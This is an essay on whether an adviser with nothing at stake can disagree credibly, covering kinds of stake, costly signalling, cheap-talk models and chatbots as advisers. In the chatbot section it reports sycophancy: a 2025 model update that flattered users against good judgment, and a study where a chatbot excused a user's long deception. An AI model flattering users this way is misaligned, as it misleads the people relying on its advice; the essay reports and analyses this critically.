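# Can an adviser with nothing at stake offer credible disagreement?

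## What an adviser can have at stake

An adviser is a person or system that gives a view to someone else, who then decides. People judge advisers by what they know and by what they would lose if they were wrong. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb made this habit a rule in *Skin in the Game*, and his publisher, Penguin, prints the bluntest version: "Never trust anyone who doesn't have skin in the game." Economists have studied parts of the question in work on signalling, philosophers in work on testimony (when to believe what other people say), and psychologists in experiments on advice and research on psychotherapy. Most of that work is about human advisers, so chatbots, which many people now consult about their own lives, are an awkward new case for it.

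Suppose a woman wants to put her savings into a bakery. She has a shop in mind and a page of figures. She shows the plan to a friend, a consultant she pays for an afternoon, an anonymous reviewer on a small-business forum, and a chatbot. All four tell her that the rent is too high for the sales she can expect and that the bakery will close within a year.

The friend risks an unpleasant evening and possibly the friendship. The consultant keeps the fee whatever happens, but might have sold her a second afternoon by giving a kinder verdict. Taleb tells readers to avoid advice from people who give it for a living "unless there is a penalty for their advice". The reviewer has spent only ten minutes, but may have a stake the woman can't know about, such as owning the café across the road. As for the chatbot, Sherry Turkle, who studies at MIT how people relate to machines, writes in *Reclaiming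 Conversation in the Age of AI* that a machine "has no stake in the conversation", takes no risk and has no commitment. She was thinking of people who tell a chatbot their troubles, but the remark applies equally to a business plan.

### Five stakes

"Something to lose" runs together at least five things, and they come apart.

An adviser has an *interest in the outcome* when the adviser gains or loses by what the hearer decides. The café owner who writes an unsigned comment has almost nothing else at stake. The comment is free to post and nobody can trace it, but the woman's decision may be worth thousands a year to the owner. Courts try to remove this kind of stake. A judge with tenure draws the same salary whichever side wins, and the losing side cannot have her dismissed. Judges decide rather than advise, but the arrangement illustrates the idea. A disinterested adviser has no interest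 in the outcome but may still have other things to lose, as the judge has her standing among lawyers.

The *cost of speaking* is what an adviser loses by giving advice, whether or not the advice is true. For example, an engineer tells a regulator that her employer faked its safety tests, and she loses her job the same week. She would have lost it even if she had misread the tests. She gains nothing when the regulator acts, and she will probably never advise that regulator again.

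A *penalty for error* is a loss the adviser suffers only if the advice proves false or careless. For example, a surveyor inspects a house for a buyer he will not meet again. His fee is the same whether or not she buys, but he owes her damages if he overlooks rot that a competent surveyor would have found. He also cares about his firm's reputation, so the penalty is not quite his only stake. Unlike the engineer, a surveyor who does the work properly can expect to pay almost nothing.

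*Reputation* is what others expect of a lasting, identifiable adviser because of its past advice. A pseudonym can be enough to identify an adviser. A forecaster who posts election probabilities under a pseudonym, and leaves every old forecast up for anyone to score, has no employer to offend and no client who could sue, but she would lose her record if she started again under another pseudonym. The forum reviewer signs nothing, so has no such record even after being right a hundred times.

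A *relationship*, finally, is a continuing bond in which the hearer believes the adviser cares how things go for them. A mother who knows nothing about bakeries has this with her daughter. She may also have a small interest in the outcome, since a daughter without savings might move back home. This stake is odd because it rests on the hearer's belief. A parent who had stopped caring but kept up the weekly calls would have the same influence until the daughter found out. Turkle requires more than the hearer's belief. On her account, empathy means caring that one is in another person's place and committing to stay, and this commitment gives someone a stake in helping a neighbour.

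Most advisers have more than one kind of stake, and these can conflict. A consultant who hopes to be hired again has a reason to give a kind verdict, but inaccurate advice could damage the consultant's reputation if clients discuss it with each other.

### Deserving belief and getting it

Disagreement is credible when it gives the hearer good reason to change their mind. It is accepted when it changes their belief or decision, whether or not it should. The two often occur together, so it is easy to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

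*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an experiment that shows people can accept advice that isn't credible. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so nobody who understood the choice had a reason to take the worse fund. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the effect. The participants had no existing plan to give up, so the experiment is about advice more than disagreement.

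Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, found that an early version of the chatbot gave highly inconsistent moral advice. A source that gives opposite verdicts when a question is reworded gives little reason to believe either one. Yet the advice shifted users' moral judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it influenced them. Human advisers can also have more influence than their advice deserves. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* reviews research in which people followed advisers more readily the more expert they thought the advisers were. It also describes a series of experiments with a word-search game, in which players coached by the top scorers did no better than players coached by low scorers.

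The reverse case, credible disagreement that nobody acts on, occurred at OpenAI in April 2025. Before the company released an update to its GPT-4o model, experienced staff tested the new version, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the formal tests looked good and a small group of users liked the model. Three days after the release, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of good judgment. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Their warning was vague, and none of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy, which may be part of why the company gave more weight to the other results. Still, the testers knew the product and had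 used it at length, so the company had good reason to hesitate before anyone knew how the release would turn out.

### Why disagreement is the harder test

A tourist who asks for directions has no route in mind, but the woman with the bakery already has a plan, reasons for it and probably some months of hope invested in it. A critic has to overcome all of that, and she may take the criticism personally. She is also more likely to wonder about a critic's motives, while few people ask what an adviser stands to lose when the adviser agrees with them.

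Agreement, meanwhile, easily wins trust. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) describes a study in which participants rated flattering chatbot answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot for advice. They could not tell the two kinds of answer apart and considered both equally neutral. In one example, a user asked about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model replied that this behaviour, though unconventional, seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Participants would presumably have rated an adviser who called it a deception as less trustworthy.

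This is a reason to be careful with findings that people trust chatbots. Scientific American mentions a preprint in which people rated language models' answers to moral quandaries as more trustworthy and reliable than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times's ethics column. That result doesn't establish how the same people would respond if the model told them they themselves had behaved badly.

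An adviser can be penalized or lose reputation for a mistake only if somebody discovers it. When people follow advice against doing something, the test that would have exposed a mistake never takes place. If the woman opens her bakery and it thrives, everyone can see that her four advisers were wrong, but if she listens to them and stays in her job, nobody finds out whether the bakery would have succeeded.

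### The chatbot and the company behind it

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. Its developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trains it on examples of good answers written by people or other models. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the developer scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

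Some of those scores come from human ratings. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users in its April 2025 update. In the system card (a report on testing and safety) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions crowd workers whose tasks include choosing the answers they prefer.

The chatbot itself lacks most of the five stakes. Nothing changes for it if the bakery opens, and it loses no more by giving an unwelcome answer than a welcome one. Andrew Lo, who directs the Laboratory for Financial Engineering at MIT's business school, worries that AI faces no penalty for error. According to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*, Lo holds that AI already has the financial knowledge to replace human advisers but lacks their legal duty to act in the client's interest. Deb Roy, who directs MIT's Center for Constructive Communication, argues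 more generally in *Words Without Consequence* (2026, reprinted in part by MIT News) that social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation all "presuppose a continuous agent", one whose future its own words can make worse. Roy writes that with a language model there is no such agent for the stakes to attach to.

Users keep track of how reliable a given chatbot is, and human ratings reshape the model, so bad answers have consequences of a sort. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, nevertheless deny that anyone can sanction a language model. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) lays out the argument that sanctioning a speaker requires that others track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Training on ratings might make a model sensitive in this way, but it doesn't make losing credibility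 bad for the model. Butlin and Viebahn compare a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but nothing bad has happened to it.

They suggest that losing credibility could be bad for a chatbot probably only if it were conscious or cared about something, and they saw little reason to think that the chatbots of the time met either condition. Anthropic's system card now has a chapter on model welfare, including tests of the model's preferences among tasks, so at least one developer considers the question worth investigating. But preferring some tasks to others would not give a model a stake in how well a bakery does.

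A relationship requires only that the hearer believes the adviser cares, so a chatbot can have the effect of a stake without having one. Turkle studied digital pets and companion robots for years, and reports that people drawn into even very simple exchanges with them come to believe that the object cares for them. By 2025 OpenAI had noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. Some of those users may well take a correction from it as they would from a friend.

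The developer does have things to lose. Anthropic calls Claude "central to Anthropic's commercial success" in *Claude’s constitution*, a document about the company's aims and its model. Whether one bakery opens makes no commercial difference to a developer, but every developer would like the baker to come back, and how the developer makes money from her affects which return visits are valuable to it. According to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would bring advertising to the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues against advertising because it rewards a company for how long people spend with a chatbot and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic had its own interest in this argument, since it was running commercials against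 advertising in chatbots that same season. A company that depends on subscriptions also needs its customers to return.

Who is responsible for a particular reply is a separate question from what the law makes developers pay. Williams and Bayne cite the philosopher Philip Nickel, who holds that responsibility for artificial speech lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all". In *Building accountability behind our words — and AI’s — in civic conversations*, an interview with Peter Dizikes (2026), Roy wants someone to be answerable for every piece of text in public life, whatever produced it.

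So the chatbot itself has little at stake, but the company that built it does have a stake, though one that depends little on any single answer. OpenAI explained itself publicly in 2025 because of how its model was treating users in general. If ChatGPT had been wrong about one bakery, OpenAI would probably never have heard about it, whereas a surveyor who misses the rot in one house can expect a complaint from the buyer.

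## Costly signals and the penalty for false ones

Many people would trust the engineer more than the surveyor, because she lost her job for what she said. For decades, the leading biological theory of signals seemed to support this view. A signal is anything one party does that gives another information about something hidden, and the theory held that signals are honest because they are costly.

### The peacock and the diploma

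In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the peacock's train, which seems to endanger the bird, is a *handicap*. A male who survives in spite of it shows peahens that he is strong. Darwin had instead argued that such ornaments win enough matings to make up for the danger. Zahavi reasoned that if the train were no burden, weak males would grow one too and peahens would learn to ignore it. He extended the idea to all animal signals and called it the handicap principle. In a 1997 book, he and Avishag Zahavi wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". According to *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he took to vindicate Zahavi. The principle then spread to the social sciences, where researchers used it to explain generosity, risk-taking and religious ritual.

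The economist Michael Spence had worked out a related idea in 1973. Employers can't see which applicants are productive, but they can see who has a degree. Able applicants can set themselves apart by getting an education that is costly and otherwise useless, as de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) summarize the result in *Money talks?*.

The degree can signal ability even if it costs able students nothing, as long as it costs less able students more than they would gain from it. Suppose a degree raises a person's lifetime pay by $50,000, and costs an able student $30,000 in fees and effort and a less able one $70,000. Only able students enrol, so employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability. If the college raises its fees by $30,000, nobody enrols. If it instead cuts them by $30,000, the less able student's cost falls to $40,000, everyone enrols, and employers learn nothing from the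 degree. But if the college gives the $30,000 only to able students, as a scholarship, their cost falls to zero and the degree is as informative as it was at the original fees.

### When only honest senders speak

Let B be what a sender gains when the receiver believes the signal, H what an honest sender pays to send it, and D what a dishonest sender pays. An honest sender speaks if H is less than B. A dishonest one keeps quiet if D is more than B. So only honest senders speak when

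H < B < D.

The cost that honest senders pay, H, can be zero, or even negative when the truth is pleasant to say. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) proved that H has no effect on whether honesty is stable in a general class of games between one sender and one receiver.

Grafen's model meets the same condition. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) takes a worked example from it in which a male's fitness is his mating success multiplied by his chance of survival. That chance is q to the power a, where q is his quality, between 0 and 1, and a is how strongly he displays, so each extra unit of display multiplies his chance of survival by q. Suppose an extra unit also raises mating success by 60%. A male with quality 0.7 gains, because his fitness changes by a factor of 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12.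 For a male with quality 0.5, the factor is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so he would lose a fifth of his fitness by copying and does best not to. The better male does give up some survival, which is why the model looked like support for Zahavi, but the weaker male stays honest because of the fitness he would lose by pretending.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn conclude that signals stay honest because deception is costly, not because honest signals are. They point out that dishonest signals can be costly too, as when a bird feigns a broken wing and attracts predators to itself. An edible butterfly can copy the wing pattern of a toxic one because the pattern is no more costly for it than for the toxic one. They want biologists to drop the handicap principle and speak of trade-offs instead of costs, because a cost means little unless the benefit is also known. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since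 many biologists use "handicap" for any signal that is more costly for cheats. On the substance, the critics seem to be right, at least in theory.

An experiment in Budapest supports them. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had 196 students play a game in which a sender, secretly of high or low quality, showed a receiver one of two signs. The receiver then decided whether to hand over a resource. Every sender wanted it and earned 1,200 forints for getting it, but receivers earned money only by giving it to high-quality senders or refusing low-quality ones. The researchers varied two things separately:

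- the price of the "high" sign for a high-quality sender, who in different treatments received 100 forints for using it, used it free, or paid 100
- how much more the "high" sign cost than the other one, which was nothing for anybody, 1,500 for everybody, or 200 for high-quality senders and 1,500 for low-quality ones.

Only the 200/1,500 treatments satisfy the condition, since 1,200 lies between those two figures. The price honest senders paid made no significant difference. Signs matched quality 59% of the time when the honest sign earned money, 57% when it was free and 60% when it cost money. The relative cost of faking mattered a good deal. Honesty was 49% when the signs had the same price, 56% when the price difference was the same for everyone and 71% when faking was more expensive. That is still well short of full honesty. Over twenty rounds the students moved part of the way to the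 outcome that game theorists predict, but even in the best treatments receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time.

The engineer loses her job whether or not she read the tests correctly, so H equals D and no B can lie between them. Her sacrifice can still be informative in another way, which H. C. J. Godfray modelled for begging chicks. A hungry chick gains more from food than a well-fed one, so even if begging harms both equally, it may be worthwhile only for the hungry one. Likewise, an engineer convinced that the tests were faked presumably cares more about the regulator's response than one who is bluffing. Losing her job is therefore good evidence that she means what she says. It is weak evidence that she read the tests carefully, because a sincere engineer who had misread them would have cared just as much.

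### Penalties that depend on detection

For most advice, the penalty for saying something false comes later, if at all. D is then the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, P. Suppose misleading a client is worth 10 to an adviser, and the client finds out one time in five. To deter the adviser, 0.2 × P must exceed 10, so P must exceed 50. If a client who finds out also takes back the 10, the adviser keeps it only four times in five, and P need only exceed 40. If the adviser keeps the 10 but the chance of detection is 2%, P must exceed 500. When bad advice keeps a bakery from ever opening, the chance of detection is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

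Careful advisers make mistakes too, and a client may blame them for it. H is then no longer zero. If a careful adviser also gains 10 from being believed, and clients penalize one careful adviser in twenty by mistake, only careful advisers speak when

0.05 × P < 10 < 0.2 × P,

which holds for penalties between 50 and 200. Above 200, careful advisers keep quiet as well. This is a particular danger for disagreement, because a critic can nearly always just say nothing.

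Some animals punish false signals. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports an experiment in which researchers altered the facial stripes of a cooperative fish so that they no longer matched the individual. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as control fish. Those with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much, so fish that appeared to claim too little were also punished. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes a model in which agents remember nothing about each other and punish whoever has deceived them. In this model, signals become reliable if the punishment is harsh enough.

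The agents in that model are always willing to punish, but people have to decide whether checking is worth the trouble, which matters a great deal.

### Alf, Betty and another bakery

Philosophers have used signalling theory to explain why a plain statement is evidence that the speaker believes it. Mitchell Green proposed in 2009 that assertions are handicaps. Anyone who asserts something takes on a liability, since they risk losing credibility if they lack good grounds. Graham (2020), in *Assertions, Handicaps, and Social Norms*, replied that the norms of assertion are deterrents, because a truthful speaker loses nothing, whereas even an honest peacock has to carry his train. Graham also held that a handicap can show only the quality it wastes. In an example from Bruner (2024), in *Assertions*, a suburban man who spends $80,000 on a pickup truck to fetch groceries proves that he had money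 to waste. Speakers can't prove their credibility this way, by wasting it.

The peacock comparison doesn't settle the question, because in later models of costly signalling honest senders give up nothing. But the liability Green describes does depend on someone discovering the fault, and Bruner agrees with Graham that this makes it a deterrent. A deterrent works only if the hearer can find out the truth and punish the speaker hard enough to outweigh the gain. Bruner asks how much evidence an assertion provides when the hearer can do both but has to give something up to do so.

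In Bruner's example, Alf wants to open a bakery and Betty has inherited money. She will invest if and only if Alf believes the market is good. Alf always knows whether it is, and he wants her money either way. The market is good with probability q, in which case Alf truthfully says so and both gain 1. If it is bad and Alf is honest, he stays silent, and he gets 0 and Betty gets 1. If he lies and she believes him, he gets 1 and she gets 0. Betty can investigate, which reduces her payoff by m. If she catches Alf lying, she keeps her money and punishes him, which reduces her payoff by a further c and his by s.

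Neither of them can settle on one policy. If Alf were always honest, Betty would stop investigating, and then Alf would do better to lie. If he always lied, she would investigate (provided that bad markets were common enough), and he would do better to be honest. The stable outcome is a mixture, in which Alf lies just often enough that Betty doesn't care whether she investigates. An investigation costs her m every time and pays off only when the market is bad and Alf is lying, when it saves her 1 at the price of c. If x is the share of bad markets in which he lies, she is indifferent when

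(1 − q) × x × (1 − c) = m.

Bruner takes q = 0.66, m = 0.2 and c = 0.4. Then x = 0.2 / (0.34 × 0.6), or about 0.98, so Alf lies 98% of the time in a bad market. The probability that he believes the market is good is 0.66 before he speaks and 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.98), or 0.6644, after he says it is good. Betty learns almost nothing from his claim, even though she can investigate perfectly and punish as she likes.

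With the same costs, other values of q give these results:

| Chance that the market is good | How often Alf lies in a bad market | Chance that he believes it when he calls it good |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 48% | 47% |
| 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 66% | 98% | 66.4% |

Bruner measures the strength of the evidence by the logarithm of the later probability divided by the earlier one. For q = 0.66 Bruner gives 0.0291, but that is the later probability for q = 0.01. The correct value is about 0.0067. An assertion that Alf would make only if he believed it would score 0.4155, so by this measure the evidence is about sixty times weaker, not fourteen, which helps Bruner's argument. Bruner admits that the example is somewhat extreme. The value 0.66 is just below two thirds, and above two thirds investigating is no longer worthwhile at these costs and Alf can lie every time.

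A harsher penalty does not change how often Alf lies, because s does not appear in the equation for x. It affects only Betty, who investigates with probability 1 / (1 + s). If the penalty is four times what Alf gains by lying, she investigates one time in five, which matches the earlier figures of 40, 10 and 20%. If it is nine times the gain, she investigates one time in ten. The earlier calculation treated the chance of detection as fixed. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is treating an opponent who adapts as if he were part of the natural surroundings.

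Lowering the cost of checking does help. If that cost, m, falls from 0.2 to 0.02 in Bruner's main example, Alf lies in about 10% of bad markets instead of 98%, and his word raises the probability that the market is good from 0.66 to 0.95.

So the bleak result depends on the hearer having to spend her own money or effort on checking. A buyer whose house has rot will probably find out without paying anyone to look, so a harsher penalty does deter the surveyor more. Someone who consults an adviser about a business plan is closer to Betty's position. She could test the claim about the rent by collecting the accounts of similar shops, but if that were easy, she might not have needed the adviser.

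### Guilt, and what might replace it

Alf might also feel guilty when he lies. If the guilt outweighs the gain of 1, he never lies, and if Betty knows this, she can believe him without investigating. Guilt works much better than the deterrent because Alf always knows when he is lying, so detection is certain, and because nothing Betty does can reduce his guilt. Bruner describes this kind of cost as independent of the receiver. Nobody loses anything to guilt as long as Alf is honest, whereas under the deterrent Betty keeps losing something by investigating and Alf keeps getting caught. If the guilt is milder, Alf may be only partly honest.

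However, guilt about lying doesn't deter carelessness, because an adviser who believes his own bad advice isn't lying. He could feel guilty about not having done the work, but only if he noticed that he hadn't. Bruner suspects that deterrents also work poorly against claims made on little evidence, since people gain socially by contributing to a conversation.

The study by de Haan and colleagues suggests that people behave as if lying carried a penalty. They recruited 220 people at the University of Amsterdam and made half of them advisers and half decision-makers. In each of 45 periods, an adviser saw a random number between 0 and 10 and sent a message about it to a decision-maker, who could not see the number. The decision-maker then chose a number and earned 60 points minus the square of the distance between that choice and the true number. Advisers earned most if the choice was above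 the true number by 1, 2 or 4, depending on the treatment, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

The advisers' messages were cheap talk, which means they cost nothing to send, they bound no one, and recipients could not check them on receipt. But advisers could also destroy some of their own points in front of the decision-maker. Pairs changed every period and nobody learned who their partner was, so advisers had little chance to build a reputation and decision-makers could not punish a particular liar.

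In game theory, cheap talk can convey little here if advisers don't mind lying. With a gap of 1, it can convey at most whether the number is above or below 3, and with a gap of 4 it can convey nothing. Burning points can reveal the number exactly, but an adviser with a 10 would have to burn 20 points when the gap was 1 and 80 when it was 4, which is more than the whole 60.

The advisers mostly relied on words rather than burning points. They exaggerated and decision-makers discounted their messages, but the messages still conveyed a lot of information. In the last 20 periods, the correlation between the message and the decision was 0.94 with a gap of 1, 0.82 with a gap of 2 and 0.45 with a gap of 4. Advisers burned points mainly when the number was high and they had no room left to exaggerate, and it raised their earnings only then. Messages backed by burned points were less exaggerated,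 and decision-makers discounted them less. As with the begging chick, a burned point reduces every adviser's earnings by the same amount, but an adviser with a low number has less to gain from a very high guess.

In an extra treatment, advisers could not send messages for the first 20 periods and learned to communicate by burning points. Once they could send messages, they mostly stopped burning points. They evidently understood the costly signal but preferred to keep their points.

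A model by Navin Kartik, in which an adviser bears a penalty that grows with the square of the exaggeration, fit best among those the researchers compared. The estimated penalty was small. With a gap of 1, overstating the number by 2 felt as bad as losing about 0.9 of a point. The researchers inferred this from behaviour and did not measure guilt, but it fits Bruner's suggestion that an internal sanction can keep talk informative when no one can enforce honesty. The estimate was lower at the wider gaps, so the sanction seemed to weaken as the conflict of interest grew.

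Under Bruner's distinction, an internal sanction in a machine would have to penalize a false statement whatever the hearer does about it. A thumbs-down from a user doesn't qualify, because it depends on the user noticing the error, and a user who likes a false answer may well reward it. Penalties during training are a little better, since a developer can score answers to questions whose answers it knows. But these penalties also depend on someone detecting the falsehood, and they end when training does.

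Training leaves a model with a disposition. If a model reliably avoided saying what its own information contradicted, even when no one could check, it would behave like a guilt-prone Alf. Perhaps it wouldn't matter that the model felt nothing, since Betty benefits from Alf's guilt only because it makes him honest when she isn't looking. Bruner also allows for a speaker who has "otherwise internalized the norms of assertion". The harder problem is that Betty has to know what Alf is like. She can rely on years of friendship and some understanding of how guilt works in people. A chatbot's user has neither, and a model without the disposition could describe itself in the same words as a model that had it.

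### What an objection has to cost

An objection can therefore be credible without hurting the person who makes it. The friend who criticizes the bakery plan risks an unpleasant evening whether she studied the figures or glanced at them, so her willingness to object is little evidence that she is right about the rent. Something has to make a careless objection worse for her than a careful one. She might be embarrassed when the woman asks how she arrived at her estimate, or ashamed of having put a friend off a good plan without reading it.

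The penalty needed to deter misleading advice depends on what the adviser could gain by it. The café owner across the road may gain thousands by discouraging a competitor, and only a large penalty or a strong conscience would outweigh that. The woman needs no penalty to deter an adviser who gains nothing by misleading her. *Communication and Common Interest* notes that it is easy to see how communication can work without special safeguards when sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, as the cells of one body usually do. An adviser with no reason to mislead may still be careless, because care takes effort. But if skipping the figures saves a reviewer only ten minutes, a mild penalty should be enough to prevent it.

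## An interest in the outcome, and advisers without one

If an adviser with nothing to gain needs no penalty to stay honest, perhaps the simplest way to get honest advice is to ask someone who has no interest in the outcome. Many institutions work this way. A football referee earns the same fee whichever side wins. American rules forbid auditors to own shares in the companies they audit, and a judge who holds shares in one of the parties has to step aside. A referee who bet on the match to prove his sincerity would be disqualified. Taleb's rule never to trust anyone without skin in the game is wrong in these cases, because a stake in the outcome is a reason to distrust the person judging it.

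Advice is also easier to interpret when the adviser has no interest in the outcome. Suppose a competent stranger condemns 80% of bad business plans and 20% of good ones. If the woman with the bakery thought her plan as likely to be good as bad, she should think it 80% likely to be bad after the stranger condemns it. The café owner across the road condemns every bad plan and 90% of the good ones, because he wants no competitor. If he condemns her plan instead, she should think it only 53% likely to be bad, even though he may know more about the rent than the stranger does.

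### How an interest blurs advice

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information an adviser can convey through cheap talk alone when the adviser and the listener have conflicting interests. Their model is still the standard one in economics.

Suppose the woman asks an equipment supplier how much to spend on ovens. The right amount, t, lies between $0 and $100,000, scaled to run from 0 to 1 in the model. The supplier knows t. She knows only that every amount in that range is equally likely. She picks an amount a and loses (a − t)², so she wants to match t exactly. The supplier loses (a − t − b)², so he wants her to spend b more than is right for her. He earns money on ovens, but if she overspends by too much, her bakery could go bankrupt and stop ordering from him. Both of them know b.

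If she believed any figure he named, he would name t + b. If she then learned to subtract b, he would add 2b. An equilibrium is a pair of habits that neither side can improve on by changing alone, so full honesty cannot be one.

A rougher kind of honesty can be. In a lecture on the model, MIT OpenCourseWare starts with an adviser who says only "low" or "high", depending on whether t is below or above some cut. On hearing "low", the woman spends the midpoint of the lower range, which is cut/2. On hearing "high", she spends (1 + cut)/2. When t is exactly at the cut, the supplier must be indifferent between the two words, or he would stretch one of them to cover more cases. He wants her to spend cut + b, so that amount has to lie halfway between the two she might spend:

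cut + b = ½ × [cut/2 + (1 + cut)/2], which gives cut = ½ − 2b.

If b is 0.12, or $12,000, the cut is 0.26. The supplier can tell her only whether the right amount is below or above $26,000, and she spends $13,000 or $63,000. Suppose the right amount is $20,000. He would like her to spend $32,000. If he says "low", she spends $13,000, which is $19,000 less than he wants. If he says "high", she spends $63,000, which is $31,000 more than he wants. So he truthfully says "low", because with only two messages to choose from he can't exaggerate slightly.

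At b = 0.25 the cut reaches zero, and from there on nothing he says can be credible. With a smaller b he can distinguish more ranges, each of them longer than the one below it by 4b. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the exact boundaries for several values, which look like this in dollars:

| How much too much he wants her to spend | Boundaries between the ranges he can report | Her typical error |
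|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,300, $8,600, $18,900, $33,100, $51,400, $73,700 | $5,700 |
| $4,000 | $1,000, $18,000, $51,000 | $11,500 |
| $8,000 | $1,300, $34,700 | $16,200 |
| $12,000 | $26,000 | $18,800 |
| $25,000 or more | none | $28,900 |

Her typical error is the square root of her average loss. With a conflict of only $1,000, that error is nearly $6,000.

The low ranges are narrower, so an adviser gives more precise information when he speaks against his own interest. With a b of $12,000, "low" narrows the right amount to a range of $26,000, while "high" narrows it only to a range of $74,000. If the woman had planned to spend $60,000 and the oven supplier tells her to spend little, his disagreement is more informative than his agreement would have been.

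The supplier's reputation for bias hurts him too. His average loss at b = 0.12 is 0.0496, but it would be 0.0144 if he could commit to telling the truth. An honest seller would therefore pay to remove the interest, or at least the suspicion of it.

The advisers in the Amsterdam experiment conveyed far more information than this model predicts, and laboratory studies of such games often find the same. The model assumes that advisers don't mind lying at all, so it probably exaggerates how much information is lost when an adviser has an interest in the outcome. *Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) lists three ways to get more information out of a biased expert: communicating more extensively, consulting other experts and writing a contract. The woman could also look for an adviser without the bias.

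### Sharing an interest and having none

When b is zero, full honesty becomes an equilibrium, because the adviser loses (a − t)², exactly what the woman loses. He is like a partner who owns half the bakery. The result doesn't show that disinterested advisers are trustworthy, since a disinterested adviser loses nothing whatever the woman does.

For this indifferent adviser, almost anything can be an equilibrium. If he tells the truth and she believes him, neither has a reason to change. The same holds if he tells the truth only on certain days and she believes him only on those days, or if he names figures at random and she ignores him, which economists call babbling. Babbling is an equilibrium for the partner as well, but the partner loses money by it and so, unlike the indifferent adviser, has a reason to want a way out.

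The difference matters more once finding out t takes work. Let w be the weight that an adviser puts on the woman's loss, from 1 for a full partner down to 0 for someone indifferent, and suppose he has no other interest. If he doesn't know t, the best she can do is spend $50,000, and her average loss is 1/12. If he studies the figures and reports what he finds, she loses nothing. Studying costs him e, so he does it only if

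w/12 > e.

Any w above zero gives him a reason to report honestly what he already knows, but he needs a higher w to put in extra work. If spending an evening studying her figures is a loss of 0.01 to him on this scale, he will do it only if w is above 0.12. An adviser who cares about her loss a hundredth as much as she does (w = 0.01) will tell her the truth but won't spend the evening studying her figures.

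Having nothing at stake removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't give an adviser a reason to take care. A judge could have no stake in a case and still decide it by tossing a coin. People trust judges partly because they also have to give reasons and a higher court can overturn them. Sports leagues also grade their referees. Auditors are the weakest of the usual examples of disinterested parties, since the company under audit normally pays the bill and can hire another firm next year.

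The verdict of the stranger who condemned 80% of bad plans was informative because he was competent and had read the plan. His lack of interest guaranteed neither, whereas the café owner has at least studied the street. If the stranger had condemned half of all plans without reading them, his verdict would have given her no information about the plan.

### A small dislike of lying

An adviser who is indifferent between truth and noise needs only a slight reason to tell the truth. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a reason to the Crawford-Sobel model. Lying lowers the adviser's payoff by an amount that grows with the distance between what he says and what is true, multiplied by a number k for how much lying bothers him. This loss could come from a possible audit, the work of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying. Kartik studies biased advisers, but the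 indifferent adviser is an easier case. Nothing else in his payoff depends on what he says, so telling the truth is his single best choice for any k above zero.

A biased adviser has to weigh the cost of lying against an interest in the outcome. Kartik finds that such advisers nearly always exaggerate, even though they bear that cost and the hearer expects the exaggeration. If they told the plain truth, the hearer would take it to mean something lower. Near the top of the scale there is no room to exaggerate further, so advisers with different information make the same claims. As k grows, the exaggeration shrinks towards nothing. Kartik's example is a stock analyst who recommends a company's shares too warmly when the analyst's employer also does business with that company.

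Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, explains why even a tiny cost helps with a biased adviser. Suppose the supplier is babbling. He names the highest figure every time, and the woman ignores him and spends $50,000. Now suppose the right amount is close to zero and b is $12,000. He wants her to spend $12,000, so her $50,000 is $38,000 too much even for him. If he names an unusually low figure, she can infer that the right amount must be very low, since that is when the high figure costs him most and helps him least. She then spends almost nothing, which is only about $12,000 less than he wants. He prefers that, so he names the low figure and the babbling ends. This works whenever b is below $25,000, which is exactly the range where informative talk is possible.

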